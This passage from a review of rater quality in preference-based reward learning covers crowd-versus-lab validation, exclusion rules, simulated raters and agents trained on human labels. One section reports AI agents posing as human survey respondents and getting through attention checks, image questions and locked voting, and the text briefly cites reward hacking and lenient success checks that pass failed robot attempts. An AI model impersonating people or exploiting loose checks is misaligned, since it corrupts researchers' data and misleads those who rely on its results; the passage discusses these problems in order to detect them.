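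Raters can be trained for questions of taste without being told what to like. *TasteRoute*, for example, gives annotators a six-step introduction that combines questions about taste with comparisons of real videos, because people's descriptions of their own taste may not match their choices. The introduction doesn't make annotators more alike, so it can't be judged by whether agreement goes up.

Researchers who are unsure which kind of task they have can train a random half of the raters and give the other half only the question. If both halves produce the same ranking and the trained raters agree with each other more, training has probably removed confusion. If the rankings differ, the researchers should look at the pairs on which the halves disagree. They should keep the trained raters' answer if those raters noticed that an object the prompt had asked for was missing. But if the trained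 raters chose the grainier film because a quiz had taught them to, which answer to keep depends on whether the study is about the film or its audience.

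## How crowd raters compare with laboratories and experts

Crowd raters can agree with each other and still be wrong, so researchers compare their judgements with those of people they have more reason to trust. In a validation study, a crowd and a reference group judge the same clips. The reference group may be a panel of experts, or ordinary viewers in a laboratory where researchers control the screen, the lighting and the viewing distance. If the results match closely enough, researchers can use the crowd alone for later clips.

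Crowd scores can correlate strongly with laboratory scores even when the two groups rank similar clips differently. Suppose a laboratory gives four clips average scores of 4.6, 3.4, 3.3 and 1.5, and a crowd gives them 4.2, 3.1, 3.2 and 1.8. The correlation is 0.996, but the two groups put the middle clips in opposite orders. Someone choosing between the codecs used for those two clips would reach a different conclusion depending on which group's scores they used.

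Averages also don't show how often one person judges a pair correctly, which matters for a reward model that learns from a single vote per pair. Researchers can measure this by giving the crowd and an expert panel the same pairs and counting how often one crowd vote matches the panel's majority. A second expert panel would provide a benchmark. If the two panels agree on only 85 percent of pairs, a crowd that matches one of them on 83 percent is close to the highest agreement that could be expected.

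### One session of the crowdsourced P.910 test

Naderi and Cutler built their 2022 tool to reproduce ITU's laboratory method on the computers of crowd workers, such as those on Mechanical Turk. The test page first checks that a worker's screen has a resolution of at least 1280 by 720 pixels and a refresh rate of at least 30 Hz.

Priya then takes the colour-vision and eyesight tests. The page can't measure how big a ring looks on her screen, so she holds up a credit card and resizes a picture to match it. The page uses that match to calculate the right ring size for someone sitting 50 centimetres away. She must find the gap in three of five rings.

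Next, Priya sets her screen to its recommended resolution, calibrates its colours and sees examples of damaged video. The page checks her screen's brightness and the light in the room by showing a grid of 16 grey squares, some containing a circle or triangle in almost the same grey. She counts the shapes, and if she gets the number wrong, she can adjust the screen or the lighting and try again. She then counts the shapes in a second grid without learning whether she was right. The researchers later use this second count to decide whether to keep her ratings. The blurred-picture test then checks her distance from the screen.

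After some practice clips, Priya rates twelve videos: ten test clips, one gold clip and one trapping clip. Each video downloads completely before it plays, fills the screen and has to finish before she can vote. She may replay it, though workers replayed only 6.3 percent of videos. Her next session is much shorter because the vision tests appear only once, and the brightness check and practice repeat only about every hour.

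When a rater submits her answers, a program checks the gold clip, the second grid, how long the videos took to play and whether she gave nearly everything the same score. If a check fails, the researchers may lose all ten of her real ratings.

### How well the crowd matched the laboratory

Naderi and Cutler tested the system on two sets of high-definition clips, each of which 24 people had already rated in a laboratory. They ran the first set five times, on different days and with about 63 new workers each time, and the second set once. The workers rated single clips, so the results are only indirect evidence about paired choices.

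The researchers kept 71 percent of submissions for the first set and 78.8 percent for the second, which left an average of 21 and 25 ratings per clip. The crowd's average scores correlated with the laboratory's at 0.952. If the crowd and laboratory scores were both roughly normally distributed, they would put about 90 percent of clip pairs in the same order.

The other 10 percent would mostly be close pairs. After a linear adjustment for differences in how the two groups used the five-point scale, a clip's crowd score typically differed from its laboratory score by about a third of a point. If those errors are independent, laboratory scores would reverse the order of about 27 percent of pairs whose adjusted crowd scores differ by 0.3 points, but only about 2 percent of pairs that differ by a full point.

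The five runs correlated with one another at 0.971, slightly higher than their average correlation with the laboratory. The crowds therefore probably shared a small difference from the laboratory that more votes would not remove. One likely cause is screen size, because the laboratory viewers had a 40-inch display, while workers typically had screens of 11 to 24 inches, on which compression damage is harder to see. Half of the clips that the crowd scored significantly differently from the laboratory came from two conditions with very low bitrates.

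### Which checks made a difference

Naderi and Cutler also compared the laboratory scores with ratings from submissions that had failed a check.

| Submissions | Ratings per clip | Correlation with laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Passed every check | 104 | 0.96 |
| Failed the gold clip | 17 | 0.57 |
| Videos took too long to play | 8 | 0.62 |
| Failed the second brightness grid | 17 | 0.89 |

The small number of ratings lowers the last three correlations, but it can't explain the result for the gold clip, since about 21 good ratings per clip were enough for a correlation of roughly 0.95. The brightness check is less clearly worthwhile, because it removed about as many ratings as the gold clip did, and most of those it removed were probably usable.

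The researchers also ran the test without some of its parts. The correlation was 0.95 for the complete test, 0.92 without trapping clips and 0.91 without screen calibration. These differences were statistically significant, but each version ran only once, and one of the five earlier runs of the complete test had reached only 0.917. Some of the drop may therefore be ordinary variation between groups of workers.

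Downloading videos in advance had a more obvious benefit. Before the researchers added this feature, playback took at least 15 percent longer than it should have in about a quarter of submissions, compared with only 5 percent afterwards.

### Stalls, screens and missing glasses

Sinno and Bovik had a harder technical problem, because each of their workers watched 50 videos, including training. The page requested each video at least 30 seconds before the worker needed it. It also excluded phones, small screens and browsers that couldn't load videos in advance. During training, it dismissed anyone whose computer took more than 15 seconds to play one ten-second video, or more than 12 seconds each to play three of them.

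Twenty-three percent of the videos stalled, usually for less than a second. A slow processor can freeze a video that has already downloaded. Stalls lowered the average score of more than 95 percent of the videos, so the researchers left the affected ratings out of the final scores. They excluded a participant entirely only when at least three quarters of that person's videos had stalled.

| Reason for excluding a worker | Share of workers |
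|---|---|
| At least 75 percent of videos stalled | 11.5% |
| Needed glasses or contact lenses but didn't wear them | 2.5% |
| Skipped through videos by getting around the hidden controls | 2% |
| Scores too far from other people's | 0.5% |

If nobody belonged to two groups, the groups total about 790 of the 4,776 workers, and the problem for most of them was a slow computer rather than carelessness. A paired test could follow the same approach by discarding a vote when either clip stalled and keeping the rater's other votes.

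Sinno and Bovik asked workers at the end of the session whether they had gone without glasses they needed, which probably misses people who don't know their eyesight is poor or don't want to admit it. When Naderi and Cutler tested eyesight but let everyone continue, 13.3 percent of the submissions that passed every other check failed the vision test. Ratings from the submissions that failed correlated with laboratory ratings at 0.87, compared with 0.91 for those that passed. The published p-value of 0.039 is for a one-sided test. A two-sided test would give about 0.08, so the evidence that poor eyesight mattered is fairly weak.

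Differences between screens had little effect on the ranking of the videos. Average scores from workers with high- and low-resolution displays correlated at 0.97, as did those from laptops and desktop monitors. However, the page never showed workers a video too large for their display. Age seemed to matter more. Average scores from workers under 20 and those over 40 correlated at 0.79, although the younger group's averages may have been noisier if that group was small.

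Every worker also rated four videos from an earlier controlled study, as a check against laboratory results. The rank correlation with the laboratory scores was 0.99, which Sinno and Bovik treat as significant validation of their method. But four videos are weak evidence about the other 585, particularly because the four had simple artificial distortions and the others had the complicated faults of real phone footage.

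### Experts on avatars and accidents

*A multidimensional measurement of photorealistic avatar quality of experience* (Cutler, Naderi and colleagues, 2024) adapted the P.910 system to talking avatars for online meetings. Workers rated their agreement with statements such as that an avatar was realistic, creepy or appropriate for work. They also rated trapping statements with obvious answers, mixed in with the real ones, such as that "English" is spelled "Engle".

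Five experts rated four clips of each of ten avatars. The experts' average scores for the avatars had a mean correlation of 0.904 with the crowd's across the ten questions. With ten avatars, the 95 percent confidence interval for a correlation of that size runs from about 0.64 to 0.98. Eight of the ten questions also produced almost identical results, with an average correlation of 0.996 between them, so the experts' agreement with the crowd on those eight is closer to one finding than to eight separate findings.

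Experts may also be the wrong standard for some of these questions. An expert may be better at noticing that an avatar's lips are out of sync with its speech, but if ordinary people find an avatar creepy and five experts don't, that doesn't show that the ordinary people are wrong.

Experts make a better reference when the answer is a visible fact. In *RiskCueBench* (Luo, Prabhu and colleagues, 2026), Mechanical Turk workers labelled whether videos of events such as car crashes and protests showed a clear risk. Internal experts independently labelled a random sample and agreed with the workers on every video. They also placed the start and end of events within four frames of the workers' times on average. Full agreement on a sample does not rule out errors. If the sample had 50 videos, for example, finding no errors would be consistent with an error rate of up to about 6 percent.

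### Political advertisements

In *Online coders, open codebooks*, Winter, Hughes and Sanders (2019) compared Mechanical Turk workers with student assistants. Both groups watched political advertisements and filled in the same form, which mixed factual and interpretive questions. The assistants had also attended several training sessions, where they could practise and ask questions.

Hughes later joined the Pew Research Center and described the results in its *Crowdsourcing a video coding project can be as effective as using trained research assistants*. The table shows Krippendorff's alpha between individual assistants, between individual workers, and between the combined answers of different groups of five workers.

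| Question | Assistants | Single workers | Groups of five workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the candidate appear in the advertisement? | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.97 |
| How liberal or conservative does the candidate seem, from 0 to 100? | 0.66 | 0.43 | 0.68 |

The workers did nearly as well as the assistants on the factual question but much worse on the interpretive one. Combining five workers' answers removed the difference on both questions. Comparing five workers with one assistant favours the workers, since averaging five assistants would have raised their agreement too, but it is fair on cost. Five workers cost about $0.60 per advertisement and one assistant cost about $0.56.

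Winter and colleagues also compared answers to the ideology question with a score based on how politicians vote in Congress. They report that the workers' combined answers were about as valid as the assistants'.

Some factual questions required interpretation. People disagreed about whether an advertisement contained an American flag when the flag appeared for half a second in a small part of the picture, or when a candidate wore a flag-patterned tie. A sentence about clothing in the instructions would resolve the second case better than adding workers, which would settle it only by majority vote.

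The gains from extra workers also shrank quickly. A second worker reduced the typical error by more than 20 percent, a third by roughly another 10 percent and a fourth by 6.5 percent. Winter and colleagues suggest using four or five workers.

### Pay and experience

Practice made these workers faster but hardly changed their reliability, apart from a slight decline on some questions after 100 advertisements. Those who coded at least 100 advertisements averaged 98 seconds per advertisement for their first ten and 68 seconds for the 50th to the 99th. Workers who spent longer on an advertisement were not significantly more reliable.

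Removing the fastest workers would therefore have discarded good answers. Winter and colleagues rejected work in only two cases, where people repeatedly coded 30-second advertisements in under 20 seconds and so could not have watched them.

None of these studies randomly varied pay, so they can't show whether higher pay improves judgements. Winter and colleagues raised the rate from 7 to 11 cents per advertisement and later lowered it to 10, but they were also changing the form. At 11 cents, a practised worker who took 68 seconds per advertisement earned just under $6 an hour, while the assistants earned $11. The crowd cost the same as one assistant only because its workers were paid less. At the assistants' hourly rate, five crowd answers would have cost about $1.25, more than twice the cost of one assistant.

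Sinno and Bovik paid one dollar for a session that lasted 16.5 minutes on average, or about $3.60 an hour. They also paid workers whose ratings were inconsistent, partly because workers warn one another about requesters who reject work. Accepting inconsistent work makes a worker's approval rating less informative. *Brexit Means Brexit*, a study of Reddit posts, gives the same explanation for the careless workers it found among people with at least 1,000 completed tasks and a 98 percent approval rate.

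### How exclusion rules can remove honest dissent

*Brexit Means Brexit* (2026) reported agreement of 0.746 and 0.710 in two batches of labels, when the researchers had expected about 0.80. The researchers found that several busy workers were labelling posts without reading them. After they removed workers whose labels looked close to random and had others redo the work, agreement rose to 0.866 and 0.908.

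The workers removed by the rule were a real problem, but agreement was then well above what the researchers had expected from a normal crowd. The replacements may have been especially good, or the rule may also have removed some people who had read the posts and disagreed.

Excluding raters who often disagree with the majority can go badly wrong. Suppose 100 people each judge 20 pairs of videos, with one realistic and one stylised video in each pair. Sixty always prefer the realistic video, 30 always prefer the stylised one and ten click at random. On average, two people agree on about 55 percent of pairs. The researchers then exclude everyone who matches the majority on fewer than half of the pairs.

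This removes all 30 people who like the stylised videos, but only about four of the ten who weren't watching, because random clicking matches the majority about half the time. Agreement rises to 91 percent, which makes the dataset look much better even though it has lost nearly a third of the honest opinions.

The safest exclusion rules depend on behaviour unrelated to taste, such as skipping a video or missing a written instruction. *Whose Assessment of Distress?* (2026) included three items in every set of 30 posts that told participants which label to choose, and excluded anyone who failed two of the three. Allowing one mistake protects careful people. Someone who fails 5 percent of checks has a 14 percent chance of failing at least one of three, but less than a 1 percent chance of failing two. If there were five labels to choose from, the rule would still exclude about 90 percent of people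 who clicked at random.

*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) took its gold questions from items on which people in an earlier round had agreed very strongly. This works well for checking whether raters understand a category, but in a study of taste it would require new raters to share the first group's preferences. A better gold pair for video would be a clip and a copy that freezes halfway through.

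Researchers should set their exclusion rules before they see the votes, ideally in a public registration that states how many failures lead to exclusion. Otherwise, they can try several rules and keep the one that gives the highest agreement or the result they hoped for, perhaps without realising it. They should also report how many people each rule removed and whether including those people changes the ranking. If a rater passes every attention check and gives the same unusual answers when shown the same pairs again, researchers should treat that rater as a dissenter and keep the votes.

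### Automated and AI-assisted respondents

Most of the evidence that crowds can match laboratories comes from Mechanical Turk, which now has the worst record for automated answers. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) gave a short survey about drones to about 50 people each on Prolific and Mechanical Turk in July and August 2025. They flagged 8 percent of the Prolific participants and 83.7 percent of the Mechanical Turk participants as probably using a language model. About 41 percent of the Mechanical Turk participants also had closely related internet addresses, which may mean that some were working together or were the same person.

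These people mostly answered open questions with pasted AI-written text. Someone who only has to press a key after watching two clips would save little effort by asking a chatbot, so the figures probably overstate the problem for simple video comparisons. The greater danger is an AI agent that does the whole task in the browser.

Estimates of how common such agents are differ widely. *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* tested 5,200 respondents from ten platforms. It found agents in 11 to 16 percent of responses on Mechanical Turk and at most 1 percent on the other platforms, and these agents resembled older bots more than language models. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* notes that Prolific, which sells access to one of the platforms tested, funded the study and made the detection tool.

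*Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* found that between 6 and 41 percent of participants failed its AI tests, depending on which of seven platforms they came from. Even the lowest of these rates is more than twice the 2.4 percent found among people tested in person. Some of the failures may not be agents, since inattentive people may fail such tests more often than laboratory volunteers do.

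Both studies used surveys, and neither shows how well agents judge pairs of videos. Several of the usual checks would probably fail to stop agents. A model that can process video can easily read the message in a trapping clip. CloudResearch's *AI bots and the real threat to online research data quality* describes a January 2026 demonstration in which an agent got through attention checks, sliders and questions about images. An agent can also wait for the clips to finish, so locking the vote until then doesn't help.

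Gold questions about the videos are only somewhat better at screening out AI agents. Gemini 3 Pro matched people's choices on most of the pairs in *VQ-Jarvis*, and obvious gold pairs should be easier than those. An agent that passed would add its own preferences to the data, and a reward model trained on that data would learn them.

Checks on the browser look more promising because they don't depend on the answers. Prolific's *Authenticity checks* describes a tool, launched in February 2026, that looks for signs of an automated environment and detected all five agents in the company's own test. That is a vendor's result on five known agents, and it doesn't guarantee that the tool will detect agents designed to avoid it. If a video task asks for written reasons, as the Minecraft contest did, recording keystrokes and pasted text can reveal AI-written answers. Blocking pasting is less useful.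 When Xu and Malkin tried it on Mechanical Turk, 29 percent of the responses were irrelevant or as short as "yes", and some participants appeared to have disabled the block.

Careless people are still a bigger problem than AI agents on most platforms. *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* found that differences between types of platform in the quality of human respondents mattered several times more than agents or AI-assisted answers. Platforms with their own panels did better than marketplaces that combine respondents from many suppliers. The panel platforms charged more per response but less per usable response. For example, if one platform charges $1.00 per response and 90 percent are usable, each usable response costs $1.11. If another charges $0.60 and 50 percent are usable, each costs $1.20.

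A laboratory comparison from 2022 doesn't show that a crowd recruited today is reliable, even if the page and the checks are identical. Researchers can repeat the comparison on a small scale by having 20 or 30 people judge a sample of the same pairs under supervision. If the crowd's votes differ from the supervised group's much more than two supervised groups' votes differ from each other, something is wrong with the crowd or its equipment, even if the checks didn't detect it.

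## What training outcomes and simulated raters show about label quality

Researchers can also judge labels by how well an agent trained on them performs. They choose a task with a known reward and train one agent on people's labels and another on synthetic labels, which come from a program that always picks the clip with the higher total reward. They then compare how much reward the two agents earn. If the amounts are about equal, people's mistakes apparently did little harm.

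This test reflects that some mistakes matter more than others. Choosing the slightly slower of two good runs hardly changes what an agent learns, but choosing a fall over a run can. The test is indirect because the agent's score also depends on the reward model, the learning algorithm and the choice of pairs.

### Robots and Atari games

In 2017, Christiano and colleagues compared human and synthetic labels by training each simulated robot on 700 human labels and, in separate runs, on 350, 700 and 1,400 synthetic ones. Human labels ranged from half as efficient as synthetic labels to equally efficient, so in the worst case 700 human labels were about as useful as 350 synthetic ones.

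Ant was an exception, because it learned significantly better from people. Raters were instructed to prefer an Ant that was standing upright, which was a useful step towards walking. Rewarding such steps is known as reward shaping. The programmed reward also included a bonus for staying upright, but it helped less. The result therefore shows that the instruction was good, but provides little evidence of how accurately raters applied it.

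In the Atari games, agents trained on 5,500 human labels did about as well as agents trained on the same number of synthetic labels, or slightly worse. They often matched agents trained on 3,300 synthetic labels, which is 40 percent fewer. The agent trained on human labels never got past the first level of Qbert. In Enduro, though, it beat even the agent trained on the real reward, because random driving rarely overtakes a car and raters gave credit for any progress towards overtaking.

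A rough calculation shows how many mistakes could cause such shortfalls. If an answer is wrong at random with probability e, it carries this share of the information in a perfect answer:

1 + e log₂ e + (1 − e) log₂(1 − e)

Answers carry 60 percent as much information as error-free ones when 8 percent of them are wrong at random, and 50 percent as much when 11 percent are wrong. Random mistakes in about one answer in ten could therefore explain both the Atari result and the worst robot result. But real learning algorithms don't use all the information in the labels, and people's mistakes aren't purely random.

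The evidence is also limited. Each human result comes from a single training run, while the synthetic results are averages of five runs for the robot tasks and three for Atari. One author labelled Reacher and Cheetah, so outside contractors labelled only six of the eight robot tasks. Because each agent produced its own clips as it learned, the people and the program judged different pairs.

### Crowd labels on recorded behaviour

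Yuan and colleagues avoided the last problem by training agents on existing recordings. The reward model scored every step of the recordings, and the agents learned from those scores without any new practice. The crowd labels had already passed the accuracy filter.

Agents trained on nine sets of recordings of Walker, Hopper and Cheetah in the MuJoCo simulator were scored on a scale where 0 is a random agent and 100 an expert. With the learning algorithm IQL and a simple reward model, they averaged 73.29 using crowd labels and 73.7 using synthetic labels. Agents that received the real reward averaged 81.63.

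The averages were nearly tied partly because large differences cancelled out. Crowd labels were 17 points ahead on one set of Hopper recordings and 13 points behind on another. The averages also changed when the researchers used other algorithms (CQL and TD3BC) or a transformer reward model, which can give some moments in a clip more weight than others.

| Learning algorithm | Reward model | Crowd labels | Synthetic labels | Difference |
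|---|---|---|---|---|
| IQL | Simple | 73.29 | 73.7 | −0.4 |
| IQL | Transformer | 69.09 | 69.9 | −0.8 |
| CQL | Simple | 50.14 | 50.9 | −0.8 |
| CQL | Transformer | 55.65 | 52.09 | +3.6 |
| TD3BC | Simple | 51.86 | 74.8 | −22.9 |
| TD3BC | Transformer | 71.76 | 63.33 | +8.4 |

Every row uses the same crowd labels. A researcher who tried only TD3BC with the simple reward model would have concluded that these labels were far worse than synthetic ones, while one who used the transformer would have concluded that they were better.

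On three driving tasks, agents trained on crowd labels succeeded 71 percent of the time, compared with 63 percent for synthetic labels and 70 percent for a hand-designed reward. Three quarters of the crowd labels' advantage over synthetic labels came from the left turn across traffic, where agents succeeded 70 percent of the time with crowd labels and 52 percent with synthetic ones. The synthetic labels are based on the hand-designed reward summed over a short clip, so they don't account for what the car does next. Yuan and colleagues suggest that people also consider what is likely to happen after the clip.

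They also report that crowd labels consistently beat synthetic labels on five Atari games. The table gives the average and standard deviation over three runs, and the standard error of each difference calculated from them.

| Game | Crowd labels | Synthetic labels | Difference | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing | 64.5 ± 10.6 | 62.4 ± 7.8 | 2.1 | 7.6 |
| Breakout | 33.5 ± 10.8 | 3.0 ± 1.0 | 30.5 | 6.3 |
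| Enduro | 191.5 ± 8.3 | 189.5 ± 8.3 | 2.0 | 6.8 |
| Pong | 18.6 ± 2.1 | 18.5 ± 2.2 | 0.1 | 1.8 |
| Qbert | 11,302 ± 313 | 8,171 ± 2,388 | 3,131 | 1,390 |

The gains on Boxing, Enduro and Pong are much smaller than their standard errors, so they could easily be chance. The other two gains are larger, but with only three runs, t-tests give p-values of about 0.04 for Breakout and 0.15 for Qbert. In Breakout, the agent trained on the real reward averaged 79.9, while the one trained on synthetic labels averaged only 3.0. The crowd's lead there may therefore be due more to unusually poor synthetic labels than to unusually good raters.

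### The same labels can train good and bad agents

In *Preference Transformer*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2023) trained three kinds of reward model on the same human labels. On four tasks in which an ant-like robot finds its way through a maze, the average scores were 20 with a simple model, 24 with a model that remembers earlier steps, and 49 with their transformer, compared with 59 for the real reward. On one set of Hopper recordings, the scores were 12, 58 and 85, compared with 83 for the real reward. Someone who saw only the simple model's result would think the Hopper labels were nearly worthless, but the transformer did about as well with them as with the real reward.

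The choice of pairs can matter as much. Yuan and colleagues collected 100 crowd labels for each of several ways of choosing pairs. On Hopper, random pairs led to a score of 43, and pairs on which the reward models disagreed led to 63. They report a similar gain on a maze task, but the Hopper result is safer evidence because two of the three maze figures match, to two decimal places, results that the paper gives for other experiments.

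Even perfect labels can produce a bad agent if they are collected at the wrong time. When Christiano and colleagues used only synthetic labels from the start of training, the Pong agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and played extremely long rallies. The labels were all correct, but they covered only the agent's unskilled early play.

Conversely, an agent can do well without good labels if its recordings already show expert behaviour. Walker agents trained with IQL on recordings that included expert runs scored between 109 and 112, whether the rewards came from the crowd, the program or the real task. These scores can't be used to judge which labels are better. Yuan and colleagues left out the expert Atari recordings because an agent could succeed on them by imitation, but their averages for the robot tasks include several expert sets.

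*Similarity as Reward Alignment* (2025) reports consistent results across different rates of labelling error. Such tolerance is useful for training, but it makes the trained agent's performance a poor measure of label quality.

Two controls would make the test more informative. Researchers could train an agent on shuffled labels to see how well it does without useful feedback. They could also reverse 5, 10, 20 and 30 percent of the synthetic labels at random, train an agent on each set, and see which agent does about as well as the one trained on human labels. If the match is at 10 percent, people's mistakes did about as much harm as random mistakes in a tenth of the labels, at least for that algorithm and those pairs.

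### Programs that imitate mistakes

Researchers often use a program instead of human raters because it can label thousands of pairs in seconds. They add mistakes to make the program's labels more realistic. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) defined a widely used set of simulated raters, each of which departs from perfect answers in one way.

| Simulated rater | How the program answers |
|---|---|
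| Mistaken | Reverses the correct answer 10 percent of the time |
| Uncertain | Follows Bradley-Terry, so errors are more common on close pairs |
| Short-sighted | Gives later moments in the clip more weight |
| Skipping | Gives no answer if both clips earn less than a set amount |
| Tying | Answers "tie" if the two totals are close enough |

The short-sighted rater multiplies the reward at each step by 0.9 once for every step remaining in the clip. In a 50-step clip, the last ten steps have about two thirds of the total weight and the first 25 have 7 percent. If a robot runs well for 40 steps and stumbles in the last ten, this rater judges it mostly on the stumble.

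The mistaken rater makes twice as many accidental errors as Christiano and colleagues assumed their raters would.

Lee and colleagues trained agents on two walking tasks and two robot-arm tasks, with ten runs per condition. Wrong answers from the mistaken and uncertain raters often led to poor agents. Skips and ties did much less harm, and on the harder walking task they worked better than making the program always choose the clip with the higher reward. This supports offering raters a tie button when the labels will train a reward model.

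Choosing pairs on which the reward model was uncertain produced more ties than choosing pairs at random, but it also produced better agents. A high tie rate in a training dataset can therefore mean that the chosen pairs are useful for training.

Lee and colleagues tested one kind of simulated mistake at a time and acknowledge that no single kind may match real people. Two papers from 2026 combine the same kinds. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* picks one at random for each label, which changes 16 or 28 percent of the answers, depending on the setting. *To Go Far, Go Together* applies all five to every pair. Combining them makes the labels worse, but doesn't necessarily make them more like human labels. None of the five simulates a rater who presses the left key too often, gets tired after 300 pairs or misses something outside the picture.

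### Which pairs the mistakes fall on

People probably make more mistakes when two clips look alike. Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026), in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether this matters by keeping the share of wrong answers the same and varying which pairs received them. They chose the pairs at random in one condition, and in others chose pairs with similar movements or pairs for which the reward model predicted nearly equal rewards. The learning method included a step that looks for suspicious labels and corrects them.

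With 30 percent of labels wrong, a simulated cheetah earned an average of 473 when the mistakes were random and 182 when they fell on the pairs to which the reward model gave the closest scores. For Walker, the same change raised the average from 363 to 498. Each average comes from only five runs with widely varying results, but the contrast suggests that no single error rate separates usable labels from unusable ones.

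In the cheetah experiment, mistakes on close pairs did the most damage. Such mistakes are a particular concern for systems that deliberately send raters the pairs on which reward models are uncertain, because many of the labels these systems collect are for close pairs.

Li and colleagues also collected ratings from AI models that can interpret images. On a task of balancing a pole on a cart, the smallest model was wrong on 46 percent of pairs, little better than chance. An agent trained on its answers still learned to balance the pole fairly well, while an agent trained with the same share of random mistakes failed completely. Most of the model's errors were on nearly identical images, where a wrong answer does little harm. Its answers on clearly different pairs were apparently good enough to teach the task.

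### Checking simulated raters against people

*DAPPER* (Kadokawa, Frey and colleagues, 2025) checked its simulated rater against five people before using it. Each person watched 105 pairs of videos of a four-legged robot, with a reference video above them showing the correct posture. For each pair, they chose the robot closer to the reference or answered "can't decide". The researchers calculated each robot's error from its height and tilt, and used the difference between the two errors to measure how easy the pair was.

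On the closest pairs, people answered "can't decide" about 60 percent of the time. When they did choose, they were right more than 80 percent of the time at every level of difficulty. On pairs with a difference above 0.3, their choices were always right, and above 0.4 no one answered "can't decide".

The simulated rater answers "can't decide" whenever the difference between the clips is below a fixed threshold and is otherwise always right. It therefore leaves out both the occasional mistakes people made on close pairs and the many correct answers they gave.

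The simulated rater also treats height and tilt as equally important. Suppose one robot stands 8 centimetres too tall and another tilts by 4 degrees. Each is off by a fifth of the range for that feature, so the simulated rater scores them equally. A person who cares more about tilt would easily choose the tall robot. The instructions let participants decide how much each feature mattered, so some of the answers that Kadokawa and colleagues counted as wrong may reflect different priorities.

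*CLARIFY* (2025) found the same general pattern, in which people answered more clearly and accurately as the difference in reward grew. Both studies support using simulated raters that hesitate on close pairs, but neither shows that an agent trained by a simulated rater will resemble one trained by people.

In *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling* (2023), one combination of reward model and learning algorithm did much worse with synthetic labels than with human ones, and the paper warns against treating the two as interchangeable. But in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026), agents trained on eight people's ratings of single clips did only slightly worse than agents trained on simulated ratings. The people often gave different ratings to clips with similar rewards, which the simulated rater would not do.

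### When people disagree with the programmed reward

A label that contradicts the programmed reward may be right. In *PROVE*, Lyu, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared a simulator's success checks with human judgements of 6,500 attempts at kitchen tasks. People judged one attempt at a time rather than choosing between two. The simulator and the people agreed on only 69 percent of the attempts.

In one example, a robot had to place a mug under a coffee dispenser. The simulator checked only that the mug was near the dispenser and the gripper had moved away, so it counted a mug lying on its side as a success. In another, the robot had to lower the heat under a kettle. It turned the knob up instead, but the setting was still within the low range, so the attempt passed. If researchers treated these checks as the correct answers, a rater who noticed both failures would get a lower accuracy score.

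The same flaw would distort a comparison of trained agents. If the programmed reward ignores whether the mug is upright, an agent that learns from people to keep it upright gets no credit for doing so, and may score lower if this takes longer. Synthetic labels have an advantage in this test because they come from the same reward that researchers use to measure the result. Measuring success separately, as in the driving tasks, reduces this advantage.

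Raters can also disagree with the reward over the style of a movement. In *Residual Reward Models* (2025), five volunteers compared robot clips with each clip's total reward displayed above it to help them with unclear pairs. In some comparisons, most of them still chose the clip with the lower total because the other looked clumsy or indirect. The displayed totals probably made the volunteers agree with the reward more often, so their choices against it are stronger evidence that style mattered to them. Displaying the totals also makes the study unsuitable for measuring how accurate people are without help.

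The way researchers calculate synthetic labels can also make them disagree with human judgements. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) argues that adding up the rewards in a short segment doesn't match how people judge it, which is consistent with the delivery game experiments. It simulates comparisons of whole runs instead.

Researchers can find out which disagreements are mistakes by showing the disputed pairs to new raters, without revealing either earlier answer, and asking for a reason. Lyu and colleagues used a blind review of this kind when their automatic judge disagreed with the simulator, and the reviewers agreed with the judge 95 percent of the time. If new raters agree with the program and point to something the first rater missed, the label was probably wrong. If they agree with the first rater because the mug is on its side, the researchers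 should correct the reward and keep the label.
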